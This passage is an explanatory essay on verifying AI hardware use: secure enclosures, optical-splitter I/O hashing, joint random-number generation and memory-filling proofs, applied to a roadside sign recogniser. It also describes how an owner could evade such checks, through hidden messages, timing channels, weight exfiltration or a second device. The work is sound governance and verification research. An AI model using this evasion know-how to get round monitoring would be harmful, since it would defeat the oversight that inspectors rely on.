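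An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check this and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. It recommends combining several, concentrating on the most critical chips and using neutral organisations to do the checking. Cankaya goes further in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and urges researchers to give much lower priority to chips that rival states can both trust. He points to trojans that alter only the silicon's chemical treatment and not the chip's layout, and to the long failure of arms-control laboratories to agree on anything but extremely simple chips.

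For a recogniser on a pole, the most useful part of FlexHEG is probably the enclosure. A small guarantee processor inside it could also check which file the FPGA had loaded and run the inspector's secret test images at random times. Both sides would need to trust only this processor and the connections around it, which is easier than trusting the whole FPGA. Petrie and Aarne's standard for verification is that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. This suits a city with many poles, because the city might get away with altering one recogniser but probably not a hundred.

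Cost is a serious obstacle. Petrie and Aarne suggest that adding 1–2% to the price would be acceptable in ordinary cases. For a $30,000 accelerator, 2% is $600, which might be more than the whole recogniser costs. The enclosure would also have to withstand years of heat, cold and vibration without a false alarm, and someone would have to visit the poles to look for signs of tampering.

### Letting each side watch the other's device

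Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust. They rely on the optical splitter, a piece of glass with no transistors or software that divides the light from one fibre between two. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, describes the simplest type as two strands of glass fused together, which both sides can inspect.

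The proposed device sits on the link between a data centre and the outside world. It contains a processor, trusted by the inspector, that hashes everything crossing the link and sends the inspector only the hashes. The data centre's owner doesn't trust this processor, but a splitter on its output gives the owner a copy of every hash. The owner computes the same hashes from their own records, and any difference would reveal that the processor was leaking something.

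The inspector's processor could still send a message through the timing of the hashes, so the owner passes them through another device that sends them out on a schedule. The inspector doesn't trust that device, so a second splitter is used to check that it hasn't changed the hashes. Later, the inspector picks some of the stored hashes at random. The owner has to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where computers repeat the calculation and check the result. According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching an owner who had misreported 0.1% of the records.

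The owner could hide messages in some of the values in the network traffic, so the device also has to replace those values with random numbers. Neither side can be allowed to choose these numbers alone, so they choose them together. Suppose the owner picks 1011 and the inspector picks 0110. Each first sends the other a hash of its number and enough extra random bits that the other can't guess the number. They then reveal their numbers and combine them with XOR to get 1101. The hashes prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random if at least one side chose at random.

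Cankaya and colleagues tested the design only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single data-centre link often carries 100 gigabits a second. They argue that the separate components already work at such speeds in banking and military networks, and that a small demonstration would be cheap. Nobody had built the whole device. They calculate that an owner could still smuggle out data through tiny variations in a language model's answers. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 processors could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days.

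A sign recogniser would be easier to monitor. Its answers are exactly repeatable, so an owner couldn't blame a different answer on rounding. A camera sending 30 colour images a second, each 32 × 32 pixels, produces about 0.7 megabits a second, so even the simulation would be fast enough for some 50 cameras. One 32-byte hash per second would take up about one gigabyte a year, while the city would have to keep about three terabytes of images for each pole.

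The hashes would need to cover the images as well as the answers. There are only 43 classes of sign, so an inspector with the hash of a single answer could hash all 43 possibilities and see which matched. Cankaya and colleagues describe the same risk for short pieces of text. Including the images would prevent this, because random noise makes a camera picture practically impossible to guess.

The design is hard to use on a pole because it works only if nothing can enter or leave the monitored system except through the link with the splitters. Cankaya's working paper calls for continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the people who enter, the cables and any radio signals. It treats seals and physically unclonable functions as extra layers, on the grounds that tamper-proofing against a highly capable opponent is unlikely to be solved soon. The city could bypass the splitters by adding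 a second camera and recogniser to the pole, just as it could get around attestation with a second chip.

A related method needs less monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that an inspector might confirm that most of a cluster's memory holds particular data, such as random numbers, which leaves little room for anything else. The example network's weights take up only about a ninth of the on-chip memory in the smallest Spartan UltraScale+. An inspector could fill most of the rest with random numbers, then ask the chip for a hash of those numbers mixed with a new nonce, which it could compute only if it had kept the numbers. That would make it hard to hide a second set of weights in those memories, though not in the wiring, in outside memory or in another chip.

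If the camera has a fast connection, the city could move the recogniser into a guarded building and leave only the camera on the pole. The splitters could then work roughly as Cankaya and colleagues intend, and the inspector would have one room to watch. The camera and its cable would still be exposed, and this arrangement wouldn't work for a recogniser in a car.
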